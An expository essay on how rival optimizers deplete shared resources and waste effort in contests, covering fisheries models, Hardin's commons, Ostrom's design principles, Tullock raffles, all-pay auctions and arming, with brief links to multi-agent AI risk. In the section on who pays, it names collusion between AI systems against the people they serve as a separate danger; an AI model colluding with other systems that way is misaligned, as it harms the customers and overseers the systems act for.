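# How rival optimizers deplete shared resources and waste effort competing, and whether competing AI systems would do so

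## What it means for rival optimizers to waste what they share

Parties that pursue different goals in the same place can all end up with less than they could have had. Fishing fleets empty a sea that would have fed them for generations. Two neighboring states spend heavily on arms without moving the border. Economists, biologists and political scientists have studied these losses for decades under separate names: the tragedy of the commons, rent seeking, the Red Queen, the security dilemma. More recently, AI safety researchers have asked whether AI systems with different goals would suffer the same losses, possibly faster and on a larger scale than people do.

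An optimizer is anything that selects actions or designs so as to push the world toward some outcome. People, firms, states and AI systems all qualify, and so does an evolving population, even though it has no plan. Dovetail, a group that works on the theory of agents, writes in *Defining optimization* that the field has no accepted formal definition, though people tend to feel that they know an optimizer when they see one. In one influential attempt at a definition, *Measuring Optimization Power*, Eliezer Yudkowsky writes that an optimizer steers reality toward states that rank higher in its preferences, and that its power depends on how few possible outcomes rank at least as high as the one it reached. An optimizer is strong if only one outcome in a million ranks that high, but if half of them do, it is weak or something got in its way.

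### The tug-of-war

Two machines pull a rope in opposite directions, and each burns all 100 units of its fuel. Together they use 200 units, but the rope finishes where it started because the pulls cancel.

Rivals can therefore cancel out each other's effect on the variable they contest while still using up their inputs. Someone who watched only the rope would conclude that little had happened. Yudkowsky's measure misleads for the same reason. For each machine, half of the rope's possible positions are at least as good as the one it got, so each scores as a weak optimizer even though it is running at full power.

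The machines don't stop pulling because either one could win by pulling while the other idles. Suppose each has 100 units of fuel, and the winner gets a prize worth as much to it as 300 units. Whichever machine burns more fuel wins, and if they burn the same amount they split the prize. If both burn everything, each ends up with only half the prize, worth 150. If both idle, each gets half the prize and keeps its fuel, for a total of 250. Both would do better idling, but a machine that burns a single unit against an idle rival takes the whole prize and finishes with 399. Once both are burning everything, neither can gain by cutting back alone, because it would lose the prize and have at most its own 100 units left.

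Game theorists call the all-out pull an equilibrium because neither machine gains by changing its strategy alone. It is also Pareto inefficient, meaning that another outcome would be better for someone and worse for nobody. If both machines idled, each would be 100 units better off.

But opposed goals alone don't imply that rivals burn everything they have. If the prize were only 150, half of it would be worth 75, so a machine facing an all-out rival would do better to switch off and keep its fuel. *Equilibrium and Efficiency in the Tug-of-War* (Konrad and Kovenock, 2005) analyzes a longer version, a series of battles in which the bigger spender wins each battle and the first contestant to get far enough ahead wins the war. In equilibrium, the contestants concentrate their effort on at most two neighboring positions of the rope, near the tipping point, and spend little elsewhere. Where these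 positions lie depends on the contestants' relative strength, how far each is from victory and how much they discount the future.

Rivals also rarely disagree about everything. The economist Robin Hanson argues in *Policy Tug-O-War* that policy has thousands or millions of dimensions, but nearly everyone fights over a few, such as the overall tax rate, and those barely move. He advises working on questions that nobody is fighting over, because few people will bother to resist. By the same logic, optimizers with different goals cancel each other's efforts only on the variables they contest. However, optimizers with unrelated goals may still contest resources they both need, such as fuel.

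### Stocks, flows and common pools

A shared environment is the part of the world that more than one optimizer can change and more than one depends on. Its resources matter most here. A resource's stock is the amount that exists at a given moment, and its flow is the amount that arrives or leaves over a period. A lake that holds 1,000 tonnes of fish and adds 100 tonnes a year has a stock of 1,000 tonnes and a yearly flow of 100. Users can together take 100 tonnes a year indefinitely, but if they take 150, the stock shrinks, and eventually the flow does too, because fewer fish produce fewer young.

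Depletion means running a shared stock down below the level its users would jointly choose. A group that owns an oil field together may therefore sensibly decide to pump it dry over thirty years without wasting anything. If its members instead race to pump, they may recover less oil at a much higher cost. *Reformulating the Commons* (Ostrom, 2000) describes uncoordinated withdrawal of a nonrenewable resource in this way.

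The resources most at risk are common-pool resources. *The Drama of the Commons* (Dietz, Dolšak and colleagues) defines them by two properties: keeping people out is costly, and one person's use leaves less for others. Keeping people from using scientific knowledge is also costly, but their use doesn't deplete it, so it is a public good. Technology can change the cost of keeping people out. For example, keeping strangers off open rangeland was very expensive before the invention of barbed wire.

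A common-pool resource can be used under different rules. Under open access, nobody owns or regulates the resource and anyone may draw on it. A government, a private owner or a village may instead control it, and its prospects differ a good deal between these cases.

People can overuse a common pool by putting waste into it as well as by taking from it. Dietz and colleagues call a resource that absorbs unwanted byproducts a sink. The atmosphere is the largest example. A river can be overused in both ways at once, when users draw off too much water and dump too much waste into what remains.

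Ostrom's examples of common-pool resources range from groundwater basins and forests to mainframe computers and the Internet. She distinguishes congestion within one period from harvesting that destroys the stock. When one user takes an hour of processing time, nobody else can have that hour, so overuse causes queues, but the computer will be just as fast tomorrow. Overusing an aquifer can leave people without water for years. The distinction matters for AI because AI systems compete both for processing time and for the water and fuel that keep the processors running.

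Overuse happens because of externalities, which are costs or benefits of an action that fall on someone other than whoever chose it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. An AI assistant could reserve a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, so that its user can decide later and cancel the rest. The user gains a little flexibility, while the restaurants and other diners bear the cost. If everybody's assistant did this, booking a table would become nearly useless. People could already do the same by telephone, but it took too much effort.

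### Waste, transfer and useful rivalry

Contest waste is spending on winning a prize from rivals that adds nothing to the prize, and it is different from depletion. The 200 units in the tug-of-war are contest waste, since each machine owned its fuel and burned it to beat the other. If the machines instead shared one tank of 200 units, each would have an additional reason to burn fuel, because its rival could use whatever it left. That incentive to deplete the tank would remain even if there were no tug-of-war and each machine used the fuel for an unrelated job. Real cases often mix the two. A fleet that buys faster boats to reach the fish first wastes money on the race and also runs down the stock.

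Both kinds of loss differ from a transfer, in which one side's loss is the other side's gain. The legal scholar Richard Posner (1974) uses the example of theft in *The Social Costs of Monopoly and Regulation*, in an argument that draws on earlier work by the economist Gordon Tullock. When a thief takes a radio, the thief gains what the victim loses, so the transfer itself is no loss to society. But the chance to steal draws some people into stealing, and the risk of theft draws others into guarding. The other work they could have done is a social cost. Posner adds a thief who takes three radios and drops one on the way out. The broken radio is a separate loss. The total damage includes the work that went into stealing and guarding and the broken radio, but not the two radios that changed hands.

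Productive competition also has losers, to whom it looks like waste. If two bakeries compete by baking better bread, the business that one of them loses is a transfer, and the spending isn't wasted because customers get bread they value more. The line between productive and wasteful competition can be hard to draw, because inventions are useful but people can still put too much into racing for them. Posner cites the economist Arnold Plant's old criticism that the monopoly a patent confers draws more resources into invention than into activities that earn only ordinary returns.

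Agents can waste resources in a contest even when their goals are not opposed. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) describes agents with limited funds who bid for shares of a fixed resource and need their remaining money to use what they get. Each agent's share is its bid divided by the sum of all bids. If two agents have 100 each and both bid 1, each gets half the resource and has 99 left to use it. If both bid 60, each still gets half but has only 40 left. Every agent in the model benefits from all the agents' use of the resource, so the higher bids hurt everyone. The real-world example is scientists who spend their time on grant applications instead of research. Manheim extends the argument to agents with identical goals. That version is less troubling because the overspending comes purely from a lack of coordination,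 and agents that knew they agreed would have no reason to outbid each other.

Manheim also defines multi-agent optimization failure more generally, as what happens when the actions of one or more other agents lead an agent that could do well in some circumstances to damage its own results. The agents may be of any type, malicious or not, and the system as a whole need not break down. The failures covered range from deliberate sabotage to cases where well-meaning agents together push a system past a threshold that none of them could see.

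### Four mechanisms

In a Red Queen dynamic, each competitor must keep improving just to hold its position, because its rivals are improving too. In a security dilemma, the steps one party takes to protect itself make others less safe, so they take similar steps.

| Mechanism | What drives it | What it uses up | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open access | Private gain: each user keeps all it takes and bears only part of the cost | The shared stock, or a sink's capacity to absorb waste | Fleets that overfish a sea |
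| Contest | A prize that goes to whoever outdoes the rest | Effort, money or fuel spent on winning | Firms that lobby for the same monopoly |
| Red Queen dynamic | Selection: competitors that fall behind shrink or vanish | Resources spent on improvements that rivals soon match | Trees that grow tall to escape each other's shade |
| Security dilemma | Fear of what others might do | Spending on arms and guards, and whatever a war destroys | Neighboring states that arm against each other |

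The distinction between these drivers matters because they respond to different remedies. Reassurance can calm fear, but it won't stop a fisher who expects to earn money from the next catch. Selection needs no motive at all, since trees in a forest have neither desires nor fears and still put a large part of their growth into trunks that would be unnecessary if all of them stayed short.

### Loss, size and who pays

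Arguments about rival optimizers tend to conflate three questions: whether there is a loss compared with what coordination would achieve, how large it is, and whether competitors or bystanders bear it.

The usual way to test for a loss is to imagine a social planner, a single decision maker who maximizes the group's total payoff, and compare the result with what the rivals do. Hammond and colleagues use a weaker test, which is whether the outcome lies on the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes in which nobody can gain without somebody else losing. When agents' interests partly agree and partly clash, they call any outcome off that frontier a conflict, so the word covers a depleted fishery as well as a war. Losses are easy to find by this standard. *Collective Action Problems*, a chapter of Dan Hendrycks's textbook on AI safety, explains that agents who each act rationally in their own interest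 can together produce an outcome that none of them wants. Hammond and colleagues note that even if each AI system is aligned, in the sense that it pursues what the people it acts for want, the systems can still end up in conflict if those people's interests diverge.

Rivals with the same incentives can waste very different shares of what is at stake. In the tug-of-war with a prize of 300, the machines start with 200 units of fuel between them, so 500 is at stake and they waste 200 of it, or 40 percent. If each machine started with a single unit of fuel, the incentives would be the same and the machines would still burn all their fuel, but they would waste only 2 out of 302, less than 1 percent. An argument that rivals will waste something therefore doesn't show that they will waste most of what is at stake. Showing that requires facts about how much they can use up in competing and how much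 they stand to win.

Competition can also harm outsiders. Suppose the machines' exhaust drifts over a village whose residents have no stake in the rope and get none of the prize. Manheim's definition excludes their loss because it counts only harm that an agent suffers itself, and a frontier drawn for the two machines also leaves them out. Coordination between the rivals might help the villagers, if it means the machines burn less, or it might hurt them. Hammond and colleagues treat collusion, cooperation between AI systems that people do not want, as a separate danger. Their standard example is firms that jointly raise prices at their customers' expense, whereas a price war between the same firms would benefit those customers while reducing the firms' profits.

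## How open access runs down a shared resource

In the summer of 1951 the economist Howard Scott Gordon surveyed the fishing industry of Prince Edward Island, in eastern Canada. Lobster catches had not grown in years, despite many more traps and fishermen, and the fishermen earned little. Parent, Mouysset and colleagues (2023), in *Building Integrated Models in Environmental and Natural Resource Economics*, trace how Gordon developed this observation into a general theory. In this theory, people decide whether to join a fishery by looking at what the average boat brings in, and ignore that their arrival lowers everyone else's catch.

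Gordon (1954) concluded in *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource* that what people call depletion or overexploitation at sea mostly reflects the fact that the sea yields no economic rent. Rent is income beyond all costs, and those costs include what the crew and the money invested in the boat could have earned elsewhere. Owners of good fields can charge rent because they can keep other farmers out. Nobody can keep others out of an open sea, so people keep joining the fishery until it pays no better than their next best job and the rent is gone.

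### The Gordon–Schaefer model

Gordon's equations included a fish population but not how it grows over time. Parent and colleagues found that, contrary to the usual story, the biologist Milner Schaefer added population growth three years later. In Gordon's version, each extra boat always increases the total catch, but by less than the one before, so open access wastes boats and labor without ever reducing the catch. Once population growth is included, more fishing can reduce the total catch.

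Let S be the stock of fish, K the largest stock the water can support and r the rate at which a very small stock grows. Each year the stock grows by

rS(1 − S/K).

A small stock adds few fish because it has few parents, and a stock at its limit, K, adds none because there is no room for more. Growth is fastest halfway to that limit, at S = K/2, where it equals the maximum sustainable yield, the largest catch that people can take every year without shrinking the stock. With r = 0.4 and K = 100 (in thousands of tonnes), the maximum sustainable yield is 10,000 tonnes a year from a stock of 50,000 tonnes.

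The yearly harvest is qES, where S is the stock, E is the number of boats and q is the share of the stock that one boat catches in a year. Suppose q is 1 percent, and running a boat for a year costs as much as 200 tonnes of fish sell for. At a stock of 60,000 tonnes, each boat lands 600 tonnes and makes a good profit, so more boats join. They push the stock down to 20,000 tonnes, where each boat lands only 200 tonnes and breaks even. If p is the price of fish and c is the yearly cost of a boat, boats stop joining when pqS = c, so under open access the stock settles at S = c/(pq).

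A sole owner of the same water would stop running down the stock much earlier. To hold the stock steady at S, the owner has to catch exactly what grows each year. The yearly profit, measured in fish, is then 0.4(S − 20)(1 − S/100), which is largest at a stock of 60, midway between 20 and 100.

| | Boats | Stock | Yearly catch | Cost of the boats | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sole owner | 16 | 60 | 9.6 | 3.2 | 6.4 |
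| Maximum sustainable yield | 20 | 50 | 10.0 | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| Open access | 32 | 20 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 0 |
| Sole owner, q doubled | 9 | 55 | 9.9 | 1.8 | 8.1 |
| Open access, q doubled | 18 | 10 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 0 |

(Everything except the boats is in thousands of tonnes of fish, or their value.)

Under open access, the fishery uses twice as many boats as it would under a sole owner, catches a third less fish and makes no profit. The doubling doesn't depend on the numbers chosen here. *Bioeconomic Models*, a textbook treatment from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, shows the same doubling in a fishery of 3.5 million tonnes, where 289 vessels would maximize profit and open access attracts 578. The simulated fleet grows past 630 vessels before losses drive some of them out, and it takes about fifty years to settle.

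The fleet doesn't stop at 16 boats because a seventeenth can still make a profit. Once the stock has adjusted, the new boat lands 575 tonnes and costs the equivalent of 200 to run, leaving a profit of 375. But each of the other sixteen boats now lands 25 tonnes less, so the total catch rises by only 175 tonnes, and the fleet as a whole, newcomer included, is 25 tonnes worse off. The thirty-second boat lands 200 tonnes and reduces the total catch by 575.

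All this assumes that anyone may join. If a fixed number of companies share the water and each picks its own fleet size, the loss depends on how many companies there are. Two companies would run about 21 boats and together earn 89 percent of a sole owner's profit. Ten would run about 29 boats and together earn a third of that profit. So a few rivals may waste little, and profit disappears completely only if there are very many companies or anyone may join.

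### When the users become more capable

If every boat becomes twice as good at catching fish, a boat can break even at a stock of 10 instead of 20. Open access therefore reduces the stock to 10, and the yearly catch falls from 6.4 to 3.6. Under a sole owner, the same improvement raises profit from 6.4 to 8.1, because nine boats now catch slightly more than sixteen did before.

Under open access, the fishers earn nothing beyond their costs, with or without the better technology. Fourteen boats leave for other work, which saves exactly as much as the lost catch was worth. The better technology leaves consumers with fewer fish and widens the gap between what the fishery yields and what it could yield.

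Better boats don't always reduce the catch, though. If fishing is so expensive that open access leaves a stock of 80, the catch is 6.4, and doubling q lowers the stock to 40 and raises the catch to 9.6. Improvements reduce the catch only once open access has pushed the stock below half of what the water can support. The argument that capable users end up with less therefore applies only to resources that people already use heavily.

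In the model, boats also stop before they catch the last fish, because a nearly empty sea isn't worth fishing. FAO points out that this saves the species only if the remaining stock is large enough to reproduce. A species that needed a stock of 15 to recover would survive the original fleet but not the improved one. FAO notes that the model also assumes that prices and costs never change, that fish are spread evenly enough for catches to rise and fall with the stock, and that q stays constant, although in practice it often rises as technology improves.

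### Hardin's pasture

The problem gets its popular name from *The Tragedy of the Commons*, in which the ecologist Garrett Hardin (1968) imagined a pasture open to all. A herdsman who adds an animal keeps all the proceeds from it, but all the herdsmen share the damage from overgrazing, so he bears only a fraction of it. Each herdsman therefore keeps adding animals until together they ruin the pasture. Hardin noted that the arrangement may work well for centuries, as long as wars, poaching and disease keep the herds small.

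artint.info's *Social Impact*, part of an online AI textbook, has a similar example with numbers. Each of 100 people can either drive or walk. Driving is worth 10 to the driver and does 100 of damage, which everybody shares equally, while walking is worth 1 and does no damage. Whatever the others do, driving brings the driver 10 − 1 = 9, so everybody drives. Each of them then ends up with 10 − 100 = −90, when they could all have had 1 by walking. The textbook suggests a tax of 99 on driving, which is the damage each driver does to the other 99 people.

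Hardin predicted ruin, while Gordon predicted only that profit would disappear. Their predictions differ because keeping another animal on Hardin's pasture costs nothing. The Gordon–Schaefer model also predicts ruin if fishing costs nothing (c = 0), since boats then keep joining until no fish are left (S = 0). How close users come to destroying a resource depends on what it costs them to take the last of it. More recent models give different results. In *The Tragedy of the Commons in Multi-Population Resource Games* (2026), users in equilibrium never extract enough to destroy the resource. *Spatial ecology, optimal control and game theoretical fishing problems* (2022), which models fish that spread out across a body of water, has an equilibrium in which the total catch shrinks toward zero as the number of fishers grows.

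Hardin applied the same reasoning to pollution. People who dump waste into a river bear only a share of the damage, and that share is smaller than the cost of cleaning the waste first. Private property can protect a pasture, but nobody can fence off the air, so Hardin recommended laws and taxes, which he described as "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon."

Feeny, Berkes and colleagues (1990) note that Hardin credited the idea to lectures William Forster Lloyd gave in the 1830s, and that he did not mention Gordon. Karpoff (2021) considers Hardin's version weaker than Gordon's. Hardin traced the problem to free choice in a world of limited capacity and so favored coercive policies, whereas Gordon and other economists had already traced it to missing property rights. Their diagnosis led to a different remedy, and some governments now issue tradable fishing quotas that give each holder a right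 to part of the catch.

### Users who think about next year

The Gordon–Schaefer model compares the levels at which a stock can settle, but leaves out how users weigh next year's fish against this year's. *The Great Fish War* (Levhari and Mirman, 1980) models two countries that think ahead. If they leave an amount y in the sea, next year's stock is y^α, where α is between 0 and 1. In these units an unfished stock settles at 1. Each country values a catch at its logarithm, so doubling a small catch is worth as much as doubling a large one. Payoffs a year away count β times as much as payoffs now, where β is the discount factor.

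*Learning Parametric Closed-Loop Policies for Markov Potential Games* (2018) gives the solution for any number of users n. In equilibrium each user takes the same fixed share of the stock every year, and the share they leave between them is

αβ / (n − (n − 1)αβ).

If α = 0.5 and β = 0.9, one user leaves 45 percent of the stock each year (αβ = 0.45), two users leave 29 percent (0.45/1.55), and ten leave less than 8 percent (0.45/5.95). The total yearly catch eventually settles at 0.248 with one user, 0.206 with two and 0.070 with ten. Each of the ten then catches 0.007 a year, but would catch 0.025 if they fished as a single owner would.

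Patience does little to preserve the resource when the ten users share it. Even if they cared about next year as much as this year, they would leave only 9 percent of it. Sole ownership also does little without patience, because a single user with a discount factor of 0.2 would leave 10 percent.

Patient users would save more if their rivals didn't take part of whatever they saved. *Information Structure and the Tragedy of the Commons in Resource Extraction* (Amir and Nannerup, 2000) shows this by changing what two users can respond to. If both must commit at the start to their catches for every future year, their combined catch in equilibrium is exactly what a sole owner would choose. A fish that one user leaves then stays in the sea, because the other's catch no longer depends on the size of the stock. Amir and Nannerup suggest that regulators could ask fishers to submit binding catch plans,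 but they warn that the result holds only if the stock grows without random variation and one user's catch doesn't affect the price another gets.

Rivalry can also determine whether a resource survives. Amir and Nannerup consider a second growth rule, under which whatever the users leave grows by a constant percentage. If that rate is 15 percent a year and β is 0.9, a single user leaves 90 percent of the stock each year, and the stock grows by 3.5 percent a year. Two users together leave 82 percent, and the stock shrinks by about 6 percent a year until almost nothing remains.

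### Restraint without an agreement

So far the users have responded only to the size of the stock. Patience matters far more if they also remember what the others did. Cave (1987), in *Long-Term Competition in a Dynamic Game*, worked out what happens in the same fishery when users can punish past overfishing.

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.9 again, suppose two users each take 27.5 percent of the stock a year, which together is what a sole owner would take. If either ever takes more, the other will switch permanently to the 35.5 percent of the earlier equilibrium. A user who cheats would do best to take about 40 percent this year, but then both overfish, and each one's yearly catch falls from 0.124 toward 0.103. With these numbers, cheating isn't worth it. When α is 0.5, two users can sustain the restraint if β is above about 0.55. For ten users the threshold rises only to about 0.62, partly because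 ten users do much more damage when they return to overfishing.

Users of a fishery can hold back without a contract or police force if each expects the others to overfish once it does. This restraint isn't guaranteed. If all the users expect overfishing, they will overfish, and none of them can do better by stopping alone.

Users also need more than patience to hold back. They have to see what each of them takes, soon enough that a cheat doesn't profit for years before being punished. New users must not be able to join at will, or they will take what the others leave. And everyone has to want the resource to last. A mill owner who dumps waste into a river and has no use for the fish loses nothing when they die, so even a patient owner has no reason to hold back.

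### Thresholds that nobody sees

The users in these models know how their use affects the stock. Manheim describes how a group can wreck a system even if its members share a goal and none is powerful enough to do the damage alone.

In Manheim's model of group overoptimization, several agents raise a measure that tracks what they want only up to a certain point. Raising it further does harm. Suppose that point is 100 and each of ten agents can raise the measure by at most 20. No agent could reach 100 alone, so an engineer who tested each one separately would find nothing wrong, but together they could raise the measure to 200.

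In a second model, each agent controls its own variable and can't see the others'. Suppose all agents receive the same result, which is the sum of the variables if that sum is at most 100, and minus the sum if it is higher. If ten agents each choose 10, the result is 100. If each then moves up to 11, which looks like an improvement to an agent that sees only its own variable, the result drops to −110.

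Manheim's example is overfishing across several regions. Each group watches its local fish, which look plentiful enough, but once the total catch passes a threshold, the whole population collapses and recovers very slowly. Real fishing groups are usually also selfish, which makes the problem worse. A reliable measure of the total catch would be enough for agents that share a goal, but selfish fishers might see it and keep fishing anyway.

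Manheim adds that agents usually find it easier and more rewarding to work on factors that no one else is already changing. Like Robin Hanson's advice about policy, this avoids a wasteful tug-of-war, but it also spreads the agents' influence over many variables, which makes their total influence harder to add up.

Computer scientists saw early on that programs could run into these problems. Turner (1993), in *The Tragedy of the Commons and Distributed AI Systems*, argued that agents in a distributed AI system, where several programs work alongside each other, will ruin a shared resource if they use it close to its capacity. Turner discussed conventions, privatizing the resource, and Hardin's mutual coercion as remedies. Hogg (1995), in *Social Dilemmas in Computational Ecosystems*, showed that designing all the programs for a single overall goal isn't enough to avoid the problem, because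 each program acts on local information that may be uncertain or out of date.

### Communities that kept their commons

In *Governing the Commons*, Ostrom (1990) collected cases in which users had kept a shared resource going for generations, usually without dividing it into private plots or handing it to the state. The cases include mountain pastures in the Swiss village of Törbel, village forests in Japan, and irrigation systems in Spain (around Valencia and Alicante) and the Philippines.

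In Törbel, villagers could send only as many cows to the summer pasture as they could feed through the winter. The rule limited the herds without anyone measuring the grass, and neighbors could easily check it. On canals where farmers take turns, the next farmer in line waits by the ditch and notices if the current user runs over time. This monitoring takes almost no extra effort because the person who would lose from the cheating is already there.

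None of these places was under open access. Ciriacy-Wantrup and Bishop complained that economists had confused common property, which a defined group owns and regulates, with open access. Hardin later narrowed his claim too, writing in Econlib's encyclopedia entry *The Tragedy of the Commons* that an "unmanaged commons" inevitably ends in ruin. How often users can manage a commons themselves is still disputed. Hardin argued in the same entry that a single selfish user can end everyone's restraint, because the others see themselves losing out and start taking more too. Ostrom's cases suggest that people can stop this if they catch the selfish user early and have some way to respond.

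Ostrom used the cases to derive eight conditions that long-lasting arrangements tend to meet. *Design principles derived from studies of long-enduring institutions for governing sustainable resources* gives short definitions of them. The last column below covers users who are anonymous, act very fast or are spread across the world.

| Condition | What it requires | Where it is likely to fail |
|---|---|---|
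| Clear boundaries | Everyone knows where the resource ends and who may use it | Anonymous users: nobody can tell members from outsiders |
| Benefits in proportion to costs | Shares fit local conditions and what each user contributes | Global users: conditions differ too much for one rule |
| Collective choice | Most people affected by the rules can help change them | Fast users: habits change before the rules do |
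| Monitoring | Monitors who answer to the users, or are users, check the resource and what people take | Anonymous users: a monitor sees the damage but not who did it |
| Graduated sanctions | Small penalties at first, larger ones for repeat offenders | Anonymous users: offenders return under a new name |
| Conflict resolution | Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply | Fast users: the resource may be gone before a ruling |
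| Right to organize | Outside authorities respect the users' own rules | Global users: any of many governments may object |
| Nested layers | Small groups belong to larger ones that handle larger problems | Global users: no top layer has authority over everyone |

The conditions have held up fairly well outside the cases that inspired them. In *Design Principles of Robust Property Rights Institutions*, Ostrom reviewed 33 cases from other researchers' work and found strong or moderate support in three quarters of them. Some of those researchers wanted to split the first condition in two, one for the boundaries of the resource and one for who may use it. The review shows that the conditions tend to accompany success, but not that a community could save a failing fishery by adopting them. Researchers also study resources that people still manage more often than ones that disappeared before anyone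 could study them.

Anonymity looks like the most serious of the three obstacles, because it undermines boundaries, monitoring and sanctions. It also removes the threat that sustains restraint in Cave's model, since nobody can retaliate against a user they can't identify. In laboratory experiments, people who are isolated and anonymous overharvest, but they do much better once they can talk to each other. Researchers have since tried similar experiments with language models.

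Sharing a resource globally does less harm if the users are few and know each other. Two hundred governments have trouble agreeing, but each can see roughly what the others' fleets are doing. A village's methods for managing a shared resource don't work for billions of separate users unless organizations that can bargain with each other represent those users.

The effect of faster harvesting depends on whether monitoring speeds up too. If it speeds up as much, retaliation comes sooner and cheaters gain less, so fast users could find restraint easier than slow ones do. If only harvesting speeds up, users can empty the resource between inspections. In either case, fish breed no faster than before, so a fleet that overfishes a stock in a week may still wait decades for it to recover.

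## How contests use up the value of the prize

Overfishing shrinks the fish stock that fleets compete for, but in a contest the prize may survive intact, and the loss is what the rivals spend trying to win it. Suppose a city plans to give one company a taxi monopoly worth 100, and several companies hire lobbyists to get it. When the city decides, the monopoly is still worth 100, but the companies may together have spent 80 or 90 on lobbying, which provides no taxi service.

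In *The theory of contests*, Corchón defines a contest by its contestants, the efforts they can make before the prize is awarded, the cost of those efforts, the prize, and a contest success function, which turns everyone's efforts into each contestant's chance of winning. Lawsuits, wars, election campaigns and bids to host the Olympics all fit this definition. Losers don't recover what they spend, so everyone's spending counts toward rent dissipation, the share of the prize's value that the contestants together spend competing for it.

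### Tullock's contest

Gordon Tullock studied a contest that works like a raffle. Each unit of spending buys one ticket, and a contestant's chance of winning is its share of all the tickets. If the prize is worth V, a company that spends x while its rivals together spend Y can expect a profit of

Vx/(x + Y) − x.

One more unit of spending adds about VY/(x + Y)² to its expected winnings, so the company should keep spending until that amount falls to 1. If n identical companies compete, they all spend the same, and Y = (n − 1)x. Each company then spends V(n − 1)/n², and together they spend V(n − 1)/n. For a prize of 100:

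| Rivals | Each spends | Together they spend | Expected profit of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 5 | 16 | 80 | 4 |
| 20 | 4.75 | 95 | 0.25 |

Suppose two companies compete for a prize worth 100, and each company's chance of winning equals its share of their total spending. If each spends 25, neither has reason to spend more, because a 26th unit would add only 0.98 to its expected winnings. Both would be better off if each spent 1, because each would still have an even chance. But if one company spends 1, the other does best by spending 9, which gives it a 90% chance of winning.

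Total spending rises with the number of rivals for the same reason that more fishing companies do more damage. Each new ticket makes the existing ones less likely to win. The company buying it bears that loss only on the tickets it already holds, so a company with half the tickets bears half the loss, but one with a twentieth passes nearly all of it on to others.

Corchón also considers people who can either join the contest or do other work. If each could earn 1 elsewhere, they would join until the expected profit fell to 1, which happens at ten contestants. The ten spend 90 on the contest and give up 10 in other earnings, so, like Gordon's fishermen, they end up no richer than if the prize of 100 had never existed.

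Contestants waste less when luck plays a larger part in who wins. If their chances depend on the square root of their spending, rather than on the spending itself, outspending a rival helps less and everyone spends half as much.

These costs add to the damage a monopoly does. Economists traditionally counted only the sales that a monopolist loses by charging high prices. When demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, that loss is a quarter of the value the market could create. Corchón calculates that the loss triples to three quarters if companies also spend the whole monopoly profit fighting for the monopoly, though he adds that they don't always spend that much. Skaperdas and Vaidya (2025), in *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets*, argue more broadly that conflict costs economies considerably more than the pricing losses economists usually measure.

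### When the biggest spender always wins

In an all-pay auction, the highest bidder gets the prize and everybody pays what they bid. Suppose two companies compete for a prize of 100 in this way. If one of them always spent 40, the other would spend 41 and win, so both have to be unpredictable. In equilibrium, each picks an amount between 0 and 100 at random, with every amount equally likely. A company that spends 30 then wins 30 percent of the time, so its expected winnings equal the 30 it spent. Since every amount breaks even on average, neither company can gain by changing its strategy.

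Each company spends 50 on average, so their expected total is 100, the full value of the prize. The expected total stays at 100 if more companies join. In any single auction, two companies may together spend anything from nothing to 200, so they can spend more than the prize is worth even though neither expects to lose money.

Two equal rivals together waste half the prize's value in a raffle and all of it in an all-pay auction. They waste more in the auction because slightly outspending a rival guarantees the win, whereas in a raffle it only slightly improves the odds.

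Rivals in a raffle can also waste the whole prize if they care more about beating each other than about profit. Leininger's *Is it really Overdissipation?* contrasts ordinary equilibrium, in which a limited number of contestants with predictable strategies never use up the full prize, with evolutionarily stable behavior, in which they can. Suppose two companies each spend 25 competing for a prize of 100, and one raises its spending to 30. Its expected profit falls from 25 to about 24.5, but its rival's falls to about 20.5. A process that favors whoever does better than the others would keep rewarding such increases until both companies spent 50.

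### Better rivals and unequal rivals

If every company in the raffle finds lobbyists who get twice as much done for the same money, each company holds twice as many tickets, but nobody's chances change. In Corchón's formula, total spending doesn't depend on the cost of a unit of effort, so the companies do twice as much lobbying and spend as much as before. In the overused fishery, by contrast, better boats at least allowed some of the crews to leave for other work.

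An improvement that only one rival has can reduce the waste. If one company pays 1 for a ticket and the other pays 9, each spends 9 on tickets, and their total falls from 50 to 18. The company with cheap tickets wins 90 percent of the time and expects a profit of 81, while the other expects 1. The weaker company buys few tickets because competing seriously would be too costly, so the stronger one can win without spending much. The reduction is smaller when the gap is narrower. If the weaker company pays twice as much per ticket as the stronger one, the two spend 44 in total, and if it pays three times as much, they spend 37.5.

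The stronger company may also prefer the contest to a truce in which the two companies split the prize evenly and spend nothing. It expects to earn more by competing if its rival pays more than about 2.4 times as much per ticket as it does.

Weak contestants sometimes stay out. If two companies each pay 1 per ticket, a third that pays 2 or more won't buy any. Even so, Cornes and Hartley (2001) showed that total spending by unequal contestants approaches the full value of the prize as their number grows, under certain conditions on how effort affects the chance of winning.

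Letting the winner sell the prize can increase the waste. Suppose the taxi monopoly is worth 100 to one company and nothing to another. The second company has no reason to compete unless it can sell the monopoly to the first. If it could sell for 50, both companies would have 50 at stake, and each would spend 12.5 on lobbying. Corchón uses a similar example to show that easier trade doesn't always make people better off, because it can make a prize worth competing for.

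### Producing goods or seizing them

In Tullock's contest, the prize exists before anyone competes for it. The economists Jack Hirshleifer and Stergios Skaperdas helped develop models in which rivals also produce what they compete for, so that resources they put into the contest make the prize smaller. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2007), in *Economics of Conflict*, describe two parties that each have one unit of resources and can turn it into goods or arms. They pool the goods and divide them in proportion to their arms. If the parties put G₁ and G₂ into arms, the first one gets

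(2 − G₁ − G₂) × G₁/(G₁ + G₂).

If neither party armed, they would produce 2 and could each have 1, but either could then take almost everything with a few weapons. In equilibrium, each party puts half its resources into arms, so together they produce 1 and get 0.5 each. A party that moved a tenth of a unit from arms to production would raise the total to 1.1, but its share would fall to four ninths, so it would get 0.49.

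Rivals can waste resources on arms without ever fighting. If war would destroy some of the goods, both parties would rather settle. But Garfinkel and Skaperdas show that if the parties divide the goods according to each side's odds of winning a war, they arm just as heavily as they would for war, because arms improve their bargaining position. The parties in the model don't have to fear each other to do this, although fear can also make rivals arm.

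A different way of dividing the goods can reduce arming. Suppose war would destroy half the goods, and the parties agree that each gets what it could expect from fighting plus half of what peace saves. Arms then affect only part of the division, so each party devotes a third of its resources to arms instead of half, and each ends up with 0.67.

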